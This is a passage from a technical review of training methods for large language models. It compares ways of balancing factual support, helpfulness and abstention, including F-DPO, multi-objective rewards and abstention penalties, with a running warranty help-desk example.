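| Pass or fail | 37.5% | 53.9 | 37.7% | 43.0 |

For the 8B model, the pass-or-fail reward cut hallucination by 39.3% in relative terms. (The fall from 76.2% to 45.8% in the paper's introduction covers only biographies.) The model's AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% under the continuous reward. The contrast was smaller for the 4B model, whose score fell by about 8% under the continuous reward.

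Rewarding quality alone made both models less accurate. The judge gave little weight to errors. When the researchers corrected a false claim in one answer, the answer's score rose by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10. This fits the view that training on approval can weaken factuality, although here the approval came from a model.

On biographies, the pass-or-fail reward removed mostly false claims. The 8B model's average answer shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6. Correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while incorrect claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0.

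This reward gives little guidance when answers with no errors are rare. If each of 20 claims has an 80% chance of being correct, an answer passes about 1% of the time, and a group of eight sampled answers has only a 9% chance of including one that passes. When all eight fail, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. When one passes, training discourages every correct sentence in the other seven, an extreme case of the mismatch that Li and colleagues measured in financial answers.

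### Was the continuous reward a fair rival?

Chen, Asai and colleagues cite the Meta study as the source of their continuous reward but describe only a score for supported claims, with no separate term for detail or a judge's preference. The 22.8% drop is therefore evidence against rewarding support alone, not against the full composite reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found a similar problem when they left the judge out of the reward, and their model won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model.

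Three variants help explain why the pass-or-fail check did better. The first turned the support rate into a pass or fail at 50%, the second rewarded the share of claims that the pages didn't contradict, and the third rated the whole answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. All three did worse than the original check, so neither a binary score nor a judgement of the whole answer was enough on its own. None of the variants included a judge of relevance.

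The researchers also stopped training if a model's score fell more than 10% on any test of general ability. This is sensible, but it means the pass-or-fail model's AlpacaEval score stayed steady partly because of this rule.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) made a second comparison in *Only Say What You Know*, testing the pass-or-fail reward against a continuous one based on VeriScore. They scored models by combining the support rate with the number of supported claims, counting claims only up to a target for each question set.

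| Model | Original | Continuous reward | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Scores under the two rewards never differed by more than 0.7 points, and neither reward improved the two smaller Qwen models much. These scores don't measure whether people prefer the answers, but they give no reason to think the pass-or-fail design is generally better than a continuous reward.

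Luo and colleagues got higher scores on all four models with a different method. They trained each model to label the steps of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then to write an answer from the reliable ones. This raised Llama's score to 71.8.

### Would people miss the missing claims?

Visitors to Search Arena tended to vote for longer answers, so an answer with half as many claims might lose votes even if nearly all the missing claims were false. The AlpacaEval results are somewhat reassuring. The pass-or-fail model's answers were shorter after training, but its win rate without the correction for length was 59.3%, compared with 59.4% before. If the judge strongly preferred longer answers, the win rate should have dropped more.

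But the judge was GPT-4.1, and the instructions were different from the biography prompts, where the number of claims halved. A person comparing the biographies would see one with about 30 claims and another with about 14. Both contain nearly nine correct claims, but a reader who doesn't check them can't know that and may well find the longer biography more informative.

More claims don't guarantee approval either. The Meta model with the larger detail term wrote far more supported claims than the original model and still lost most comparisons. Voters may like longer answers that add relevant detail but dislike those that add general facts about immigration law. Nobody has asked people to choose between biographies written before and after pass-or-fail training. A useful test would run the vote twice, once with plain text and once with the false claims marked.

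### When the evidence is the user's own document

The basic designs also work for a document that the user supplies, but the check has to require that the document support the answer. A check for contradictions alone would pass the confident "yes" about water damage.

Claims are much less likely to pass a support check when the only evidence is one document. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the original model's biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the support rate fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Many of the claims that failed may be true. A reward for factuality should train the model to keep the true ones, even though a reward for faithfulness to the article should train it to remove them.

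*Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) adapts a composite reward to answers based on supplied documents. The reward averages two scores. The first starts at 1 and falls as errors increase, but never reaches 0. The second is 1 if the answer contains at least as many pieces of information as the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The second score stops a model from gaining by leaving things out, but it has a serious drawback. A flawless answer that is one item short earns 0.5, while an answer with enough items earns more than 0.5 however many errors it has.

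Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared several designs directly, using 4,000 training prompts, half of them with documents. Their strict reward is 1 only if every factual sentence has support. A second version adds the Meta study's terms for detail and a judge's preference, each with a weight of 0.1. A third uses a *rubric*, a list of required and optional points that a good answer to that particular question should cover. Covering all the required points earns a coverage score of 0.8, and the optional points supply the rest. The full reward is

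$$0.5\,G+0.4\,C+0.1\,W,$$

where $G$ is the strict support score, $C$ the coverage and $W$ the judge's verdict.

The table shows results on FACTS Grounding, where every question comes with a document. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen3-4B, and the second is for a Llama-8B model trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage, out of 100 | Claims per answer |
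|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.7% / 39.8% | 64.5 / 65.2 | 9.7 / 16.4 |
| Strict support | 85.5% / 78.1% | 45.6 / 46.9 | 4.6 / 7.6 |
| Strict support, detail and judge | 75.8% / 65.5% | 57.9 / 36.5 | 8.9 / 7.9 |
| Strict support, rubric and judge | 60.8% / 77.3% | 78.7 / 73.8 | 15.5 / 13.7 |
| Rubric only | 27.1% / 19.3% | 87.8 / 88.3 | 28.5 / 27.3 |

The strict reward roughly halved the number of claims, as pass-or-fail training had done on biographies, but here the answers also lost points that readers needed. Adding detail and a judge to the reward restored most of Qwen's claims but did not help Llama. Adding the rubric improved both support and coverage over the original models, and Llama kept almost all of the gain in support from the strict reward.

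The strict reward also affected tasks with no document. In creative writing, it lowered Qwen's win rate against a fixed rival from 20.8% to 10.8%, while the reward with the rubric raised it to 29.2%. These results suggest that the original models had considerable room to improve accuracy and usefulness together. However, the coverage scores probably overstate the rubric-trained models' performance, because training and evaluation used the same kind of rubric and no people judged the answers.

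The table below compares the designs on the warranty example, with the warranty as the only evidence and each short answer counted as one claim. Except for the copied sentence, the judge prefers every answer to the reference answer. The rubric has one required point, that the warranty doesn't mention water damage, and one optional point, a suggestion to ask the manufacturer.

| Answer | Pass unless contradicted | Strict support | Meta's composite ($\lambda=0$, $\mu=0.1$) | Support, rubric and judge |
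|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident yes | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "The warranty doesn't mention water damage" | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Copied battery sentence | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Confident yes, plus four supported facts from the warranty | 1 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

The composite reward ranks the false assurance above the honest answer because the claim about water damage counts as only one of five, and the other four are harmless facts. The strict check detects the false assurance but doesn't distinguish the honest answer from the copied sentence. Only the reward with the rubric ranks the honest answer clearly first.

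That result depends on the rubric accounting for what the warranty leaves out. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash write the rubrics from the question and any available document. If a rubric listed "explain the water-damage cover" as a required point, the assistant would earn reward for describing a clause that doesn't exist.

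## Changing the preference data, the weights or the constraints

DPO has no reward formula where a developer could add a term for support, so any correction has to go into the answer pairs or the loss. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) changed both in F-DPO, the method they present in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*.

### Correcting the pairs

When raters prefer a confident false answer to a true one, ordinary DPO trains the model towards the false one. F-DPO gives each answer a label $h$, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, let $\Delta h=h_r-h_c$. A value of −1 means that the raters chose a false answer over a true one, and F-DPO swaps the two. The loss is then

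$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big),$$

where $m$ is the gap in the ordinary DPO loss: how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one.

After the swap, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is false and 0 if both answers have the same label. When it is 0, the loss is ordinary DPO. F-DPO therefore ranks the two answers by factuality, and by the raters' preference only when their labels are the same.

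In F-DPO, $\lambda$ keeps the training push strong on pairs with one true and one false answer. The push is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta(m-\lambda\Delta h))$, which shrinks as training widens the gap $m$. Ordinary DPO has no $\lambda$ term, and if $\beta$ is 0.1, its push has dropped to 1% of its maximum by the time $m$ reaches 46. With the recommended $\lambda$ of 100, F-DPO's push is still above 99% at that point. *The Alignment Paradox* instead recommends capping the gap. The two ideas are compatible if the labels are right, because F-DPO adds to the push only where a label marks the chosen answer as the true one. But it adds just as much when that label is wrong.

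Chaduvula and colleagues started from about 80,000 existing preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini label the answers. They had a language model write false versions of true answers, added these to the data, and balanced the result into 45,000 pairs. They then trained seven models and had GPT-4o-mini rate new answers out of 10 for factuality and helpfulness. An answer that scored below 5 for factuality counted as a hallucination. Each cell gives results for the original model, ordinary DPO and F-DPO, in that order.

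| Model | Hallucination (%), held-out prompts | Hallucination (%), AlpacaEval | Helpfulness, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 / 8.0 / 0.8 | 0.9 / 1.8 / 0.8 | 8.50 / 8.50 / 8.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 / 30.2 / 8.4 | 1.7 / 2.0 / 3.0 | 8.21 / 8.21 / 8.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 / 23.8 / 8.2 | 2.0 / 2.4 / 1.4 | 8.54 / 8.40 / 8.55 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 / 29.0 / 15.4 | 2.0 / 2.9 / 2.1 | 8.40 / 8.35 / 8.42 |
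| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 / 40.0 / 30.0 | 11.0 / 15.0 / 9.0 | 7.30 / 7.11 / 7.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 / 9.2 / 6.8 | 2.3 / 1.3 / 1.1 | 8.10 / 8.14 / 8.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 / 14.2 / 11.6 | 4.4 / 6.2 / 4.5 | 8.10 / 8.06 / 8.14 |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models on the held-out prompts and in six on AlpacaEval. The largest rise on AlpacaEval was in Llama-3.2-1B, from 11.0% to 15.0%, or about 32 more hallucinated answers out of 805. That model's rate fell slightly on the held-out prompts.

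F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on the held-out prompts for every model, though Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than it had before any training. On AlpacaEval, F-DPO improved on only four of the seven original models, one of them by about one answer.

Qwen3-8B was the only model that became less helpful on AlpacaEval, where its helpfulness fell slightly and its hallucination rate rose slightly. On the held-out prompts, it had the largest fall in hallucination of any model, and its helpfulness rose from 4.76 to 7.07. Chaduvula and colleagues cite that fall in hallucination to call the AlpacaEval result a local trade-off, but this isn't evidence of a trade-off, because helpfulness and hallucination improved together on one test and worsened together on the other.

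The held-out results probably overstate how well the method works, since GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the finished models. Its factuality score also reflects more than whether an answer is true. When a user asked for a sneaky way to divorce without lawyers or the authorities noticing, GPT-4o-mini gave a playful, compliant answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because the answer promoted illegal behaviour. Some of the measured fall in hallucination may therefore come from the models answering more cautiously. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which don't depend on this judge, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

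Most of the benefit came from the changed loss. For Qwen3-8B, swapping mislabelled pairs without the extra margin reduced hallucination from ordinary DPO's 30.2% to 28.0%, and the margin without the swap reduced it to 15.0%. The formula suggests that the margin works without the swap because $\Delta h$ is −1 in an unswapped pair where the raters chose the false answer, so the push is almost zero and the pair has almost no effect on training.

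F-DPO's labels record whether an answer is true about the world, but a developer could instead label whether the source supports it. If raters preferred the confident yes to the statement that the warranty doesn't mention water damage, F-DPO would then swap the pair. The developer would need to word the labelling rule carefully, because Chaduvula and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to mark vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. It might mark both warranty answers that way, and F-DPO would then keep the raters' preference for the yes.

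*Emergent Unfaithfulness* compared how often models faithfully summarised documents that agreed with what they had learned and documents that contradicted it. It proposed that the gap between the two rates arose because DPO pairs built to favour harmless and helpful answers had marked faithful summaries of objectionable claims as rejected. Making those summaries the chosen answers and rerunning DPO cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 percentage points. In a related experiment the gap was already 9.7 points after SFT, so the new pairs seem to have removed most of what DPO had added. Leaving out the safety data altogether reduced the gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, and the model's safety score fell from 80.1 to 48.4.

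### Acting only where the aims clash

F-DPO treats every pair with one true and one false answer alike, even when the true answer was already preferred. *Conflict-Aware Adaptive Alignment for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, models when truthfulness and helpfulness conflict and adjusts the margin, and with it the strength of training, accordingly. The method targets the small subset of examples where the paper finds a conflict. It improved truthfulness while keeping a favourable balance with helpfulness.

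Other researchers have found far more conflict. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, describe it as widespread in the data for training on several aims. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* gives an explicit test. Reward models score both answers on each aim $j$, and the pair is consistent if

$$r_j(x,y_c)>r_j(x,y_r)\quad\text{for every }j.$$

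In HelpSteer2, a public set of preference data, 60% of pairs failed this test for helpfulness and harmlessness.

That share probably overstates the real conflict. Many requests have nothing to do with harm, so which answer scores higher on harmlessness may be close to chance. Suppose the helpfulness model matches the raters' choices on 80% of pairs and the harmlessness scores are pure noise. Then $0.8\times0.5=40\%$ of pairs would pass, and 60% would fail without any real conflict. For the same reason, a count of conflicts between truthfulness and helpfulness would need to ignore tiny differences in score.

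Removing the inconsistent pairs also has a cost. The researchers took a model already trained for harmlessness and trained it for helpfulness on different parts of another dataset:

| Pairs used | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

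Training on the consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but produced only about a fifth of the gain in helpfulness. The smaller amount of data may explain part of the shortfall. To fix this, the researchers sampled eight new answers to each prompt and built pairs in which one answer beats the other on every aim. Training on these pairs gave 84.4% harmless answers and a helpfulness win rate of 71.1%.

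*ERA* (2026) trains models that answer from retrieved passages. It estimates separately how strongly the model's memory and the retrieved evidence support an answer, and uses the difference to adjust the training pressure. This would detect a conflict between a warranty and what the model has learned about warranties, but not necessarily one between the warranty and the answer a customer hopes for.

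### Weighted sums and constraints

The oldest way to combine aims is to add their scores with fixed weights. With a weight $w$ on appeal, the model maximises

$$w\,R_{\text{appeal}}+(1-w)\,R_{\text{support}}.$$

RESET's selection score and the Meta composite reward are both weighted sums. The weakness is that a high score on one aim can pay for a low score on the other, so a weighted sum may never choose a balanced compromise. Suppose a developer can train one of three models, with average scores out of 10:

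| Model | Appeal | Support | Sum at $w=0.4$ | Sum at $w=0.5$ | Sum at $w=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Cautious | 2 | 9 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.8 |

The balanced model is on the Pareto frontier, since neither of the others beats it on both aims. But no value of $w$ selects it, because the cautious model wins at any weight below 0.5 and the confident model wins at any weight above 0.5. The developer can select it with a constraint instead, by requiring a support score of at least 5 and then maximising appeal. The confident model fails this requirement, and the balanced model has more appeal than the cautious one.

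Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, brought constraints to the training of assistants. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates its problem as maximising helpfulness while keeping the expected cost of harm below a threshold. Training learns a multiplier $\lambda$ that sets how much the cost matters. If $\bar c$ is the current average cost and $d$ the threshold, a step of size $\eta$ changes the multiplier to

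$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\bar c-d)\big).$$

The multiplier rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once the model is back within it. For grounding, the limit could apply to the share of unsupported claims.

This procedure doesn't always find the compromise that the constraint describes, because at any fixed $\lambda$ it still maximises a weighted sum. In the example, the sum is appeal plus $\lambda$ times (support − 5), which gives $9-3\lambda$ for the confident model, 5 for the balanced one and $2+4\lambda$ for the cautious one. The confident model scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 1 and the cautious one when it is above 1, so training could swing between them. A mixture that behaves like the confident model four times in seven, and like the cautious one otherwise, has an average support of exactly 5 and an average appeal of 6. The balanced model has the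 same support but an appeal of only 5. With the mixture, however, most customers would get poorly supported answers.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the learned multiplier's guarantees hold only on average, and proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the model breaks the limit. In the example, a penalty of 2 for each point of support below 5 gives the three models scores of 3, 5 and 2, so the balanced model wins. The cautious model gets no credit for its extra support. The developer still has to choose the penalty, and the confident model would win if it were below about 1.33 per point. The paper's penalty also applies to the average cost, because a limit on every possible answer would make training brittle.

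In 2026, Huang, Wang and Zhang proposed a stricter approach, in which training improves helpfulness only once an answer has met a threshold for trustworthiness, such as honesty. The model writes, evaluates and refines its own answers, which the method turns into ordered pairs for training. This needs no human labels, but a model that can't detect its own unsupported claims may approve them.

Developers can also apply the ordering to small parts of an answer. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe images and penalised any clause that mentioned an object not in the picture, however many correct objects the clause also named. They gave a small penalty to clauses that named no object, to discourage empty text. The hallucination rate fell from 11.8% to 9.4%, and the descriptions covered 69.6% of the objects, up from 50.5%. Images are easier to check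 this way than documents because the researchers could list in advance which of 160 kinds of object each image contained.

### DPO for several aims, and averaged models

A developer can also include a second aim in DPO. MODPO, a method from 2024, adds a margin for the aims that the pairs don't measure. If raters chose the pairs for helpfulness and a separate model gives each answer a support score $g$, the loss for two aims is

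$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta m-(1-w)\,[g(y_c)-g(y_r)]}{w}\right).$$

In the earlier case, 60% of raters prefer the confident yes to the abstention, a score gap of 0.41, so the loss is lowest when the fraction equals 0.41. If the yes has a support score of 0 and the abstention has a score of 1, this makes $\beta m$ about −0.30 at $w=0.5$, and training favours the abstention. At any weight above about 0.71, it favours the yes. MODPO therefore optimises a weighted sum without reinforcement learning, and it can miss the same compromises.

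*Rewarded soups*, a method from 2023, trains a separate copy of the model for each aim and then averages their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour:

$$\theta=w\,\theta_{\text{appeal}}+(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{support}}.$$

The developer can change $w$ without retraining. But each aim needs its own trained model, and averaging two models' weights doesn't necessarily average their behaviour.

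*Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* compared these methods with truthfulness as a third aim, measured by TruthfulQA score. "Settable weights" refers to MO-ODPO, a 2025 method that trains one model to follow whichever weights it receives.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.7% | 50.0% | 53.4 |
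| DPO on the mixed data | 53.1% | 70.1% | 57.0 |
| MODPO | 48.8% | 60.4% | 55.8 |
| Averaged models | 56.2% | 60.0% | 64.6 |
| Settable weights | 91.7% | 68.2% | 67.5 |
| New pairs, best against worst on average | 87.9% | 71.1% | 66.2 |
| New pairs, better on every aim | 92.3% | 74.9% | 68.9 |

Every method improved all three scores over SFT, so the starting model was well inside the frontier. Averaging scored much higher than MODPO on truthfulness and about the same on helpfulness. The methods in the last two rows both sampled new answers, and most of the improvement over ordinary DPO came with that step. The consistency test, which requires one answer to win on every aim, added another three to four points.

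### Interference inside a reward model

Most of these methods depend on a reward model, and training that model on more than one aim can cause problems before the assistant's own training begins. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. They didn't study grounding, and their models came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which are far smaller than current assistants.

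The mixed models often did worse than the specialists. They correctly answered only 57% of the helpfulness items that at least one specialist had got right, 62% of such harmlessness items, and 40% of such items in a set of factual comparisons. The 40% figure is weak evidence of damage to factual judgement, because all three kinds of model chose the right answer in only 27–33% of the factual comparisons, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

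Some of the apparent loss in harmlessness was also useful. When a request was dangerous, the harmlessness specialists correctly preferred a refusal 96% of the time, compared with 42% for the mixed models. But when a safe request only sounded dangerous, the specialists preferred a proper answer just 6% of the time, compared with 64% for the mixed models. The specialists are a poor standard for comparison because they favoured nearly every refusal, which is easy to train a model to do.

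Tanwar and Atanasova found more direct evidence inside the models. They identified the neurons, the small units inside a network, that were most active for each aim. About half were the same for both aims, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons lowered the mixed models' accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the others lowered it by at most 1.2. They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into a mixed model. The two specialists tended to push the mixed model's accuracy in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks, but there was little pattern on helpfulness tasks.

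If support and appeal interfere in the same way, a developer would do better to score them with separate models and combine the scores. That would also make the combination easier to change.

### Who sets the weights

In most of this work the developer makes the choice during training, through $w$, $\lambda$ or the rule for labelling pairs. F-DPO ignores raters' preferences when one answer is true and the other false. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that this can override what a user wants, and recommend the method for factual and safety-critical tasks rather than creative ones. For example, a novelist who asks for a courtroom scene about a phone warranty needs an assistant that will invent a clause.

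Averaged models and settable weights let operators choose the balance for each task. A warranty help desk could ask for more grounding than a writing tool, and both could start from the same training. The weight may be hard to use, though. In the three-model example, moving $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 switches from the cautious model to the confident one, and changes on either side of that range do nothing. An operator would have to test each setting to learn what it does. A limit such as "no more than 2% of claims without support" is easier to understand and check.

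*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses chosen weights for soft aims and learned multipliers for hard ones. This suggests that the customer could set the length and tone of her answers, while the help desk sets a minimum, which she couldn't lower, for how well sources must support them. If customers could lower that minimum, those hoping for a particular answer would be the most likely to do so, and they have the most to lose from being wrongly told yes. This division would be harder to justify in a general assistant, where one person may ask about a warranty and then want a story, and the developer can't know in advance which documents she will rely on.

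## When the assistant should say that the sources do not settle it

A help desk that sets a minimum standard for support still has to decide when its assistant should answer and when it should abstain. The right threshold depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how useful an abstention would be.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points and an abstention earns $a$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average. Answering therefore beats abstaining when

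$$p-c(1-p)>a,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{a+c}{1+c}.$$

If abstaining earns nothing, a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%.

Most tests of language models score answers as either right or wrong, so $c$ and $a$ are both 0 and the threshold is 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why confident errors survive the later stages of training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Adding a search step doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing convincing. This explanation supports the view that faulty rewards cause much of the problem, since it would apply even if people didn't prefer confident answers.

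Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence target $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. That penalty comes from setting $a=0$ in the formula above and solving for $c$. For a 75% target, the penalty is 3 points, although the paper lists 2.

### Three rewards for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It also tested abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

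| Reward for abstaining | Computed threshold | Abstained | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% |

Abstentions increased with the reward, as the formula predicts. The formula also predicts that raising the threshold from 25% to 50% will remove answers with a 25–50% chance of being right. The share of questions answered fell by 8.6 points, but only about 13% of that drop came from correct answers, which is below the predicted range. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% lowered the share by a further 9.7 points, and about 63% of that drop came from correct answers, which fits the prediction. These are net differences between separately trained models, so they can't show what happened on individual questions.

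Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they measure truthfulness as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same scoring rule as the 0 reward. If the evaluation gave abstentions half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

When the reward depended only on being right, the model abstained on 0.2% of questions, answered 60.3% correctly and got 39.5% wrong, about twice the share of wrong answers under the three-valued reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

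GRPO can prevent a model from learning the computed threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, show that dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size whenever a group has only two different rewards. For example, if two of eight sampled replies abstain and six are wrong, each abstention gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. These advantages are the same whether abstaining earns −0.5, 0 or 0.5. Only groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve the differences in reward, and such groups were rare in their training runs.

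### Telling a model what a mistake costs

A developer could also tell the model the penalty for a mistake. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried this in *Honesty over Accuracy* with 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on mathematics, medical and science questions. The prompts allowed abstention and set the penalty at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, and raising the penalty barely changed either rate. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. A model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong would average −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains would score 0.

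The proposed remedy, *reinforced hesitation*, applies the penalty during training. The table shows its effect on Qwen3.5-4B in competition mathematics. The last two columns give the total score on 100 questions with penalties of 1 and 10 points per mistake, respectively.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, mistakes cost 1 | Score, mistakes cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
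| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Near 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

With a penalty of 1, the model's correct answers fell by one point and its wrong answers by five. The penalty of 10 prevented more mistakes but removed about a quarter of the replies that would have been correct, so it makes sense only where mistakes are very harmful.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with varying penalties, stating the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

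He and colleagues made a single model respond more strongly to the accuracy target in its prompt by leaving out the division by the standard deviation and limiting the largest penalties as training went on. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The largest shortfall was on obscure factual questions. A help desk could use such a model to require more certainty about repairs than about opening hours, without training two assistants.

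### From missing knowledge to missing evidence

In these experiments, $p$ is the chance that an answer is true. An assistant that answers from documents needs to estimate the chance that the documents support the answer. That chance can be close to zero even when the model learned the answer in training.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model abstains when a text lacks the evidence to answer a question. The model gets each question twice, once with a text that contains the answer and once with nearly the same text but without a key piece of evidence. The prompt tells the model to use only the text and to reply "I don't know" if the text isn't sufficient. A model passes a pair only if it answers correctly from the complete text and abstains on the incomplete one.

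Requiring a model to answer from the complete text and abstain on the incomplete one prevents it from scoring well by always doing the same thing. A model that always abstains would handle every incomplete text correctly, and one that always answers could do well on every complete text, but neither would pass any pairs. Gemma 4 31B answered correctly from 76.5% of complete texts and abstained on 77.0% of incomplete ones, but did both for only 57.6% of the pairs.

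A model can fail by *over-answering* (answering from an incomplete text) or by *over-abstention* (abstaining when the text is complete). By the averages in the paper's table, 34 of the 39 models tested over-answered more often than they over-abstained, although the figure in its text is 35. Reasoning usually increased over-answering. Qwen3.6-27B answered from 27.9% of the incomplete texts without reasoning and from 56.6% with it. Some of these answers were true because the models had memorized the missing fact, but they still counted as errors.

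### How the training mix shifts the errors

Zhang and colleagues then used GRPO to train models on complete and incomplete texts. When the text was incomplete, the reward was 1 for abstaining and −1 for answering. When it was complete, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining. They varied the share of complete texts from 0% to 100%.

When the training data contained no complete texts, the models learned to abstain and passed none of the pairs. When it contained only complete texts, both Llama models answered every question, including those with incomplete texts. All three models did best when about half the training texts were complete.

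The reward itself suggests why. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the texts is complete, and a model that answers everything is right on a share $q$ of those. It earns $\alpha q-(1-\alpha)$ on average, while a model that always abstains earns $(1-\alpha)-\alpha$. Always answering is better when

$$\alpha>\frac{2}{3+q}.$$

At $q=0.8$, the two habits earn the same reward when about 53% of the texts are complete. Far from that point, one habit earns a high reward even if the model ignores the text. Near it, both earn little, so the model has more to gain from checking whether the text contains the evidence.

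The sources of the examples matter as much as their proportions. The next table gives figures for Llama-3.1-8B. Multi-passage questions need facts from several passages, and single-passage questions need facts from only one.

| Training data | Multi-passage: over-answered | Multi-passage: over-abstained | Single-passage: over-answered | Single-passage: over-abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
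| Complete multi-passage texts, incomplete single-passage texts | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Complete single-passage texts, incomplete multi-passage texts | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both versions of each text | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

When each kind of question appeared with only one kind of text, the model apparently learned to recognise the kind of question instead of checking the evidence. If every training question about water damage came with a warranty that didn't mention it, an assistant could learn to decline all such questions, even when the warranty has a clause about it. Training on both versions of each text raised the share of multi-passage pairs that the model passed from 30.0% to 61.0%. Scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following stayed close to those of the original models, but none of these tests measured whether people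 preferred the answers.

### How training can end in constant abstention

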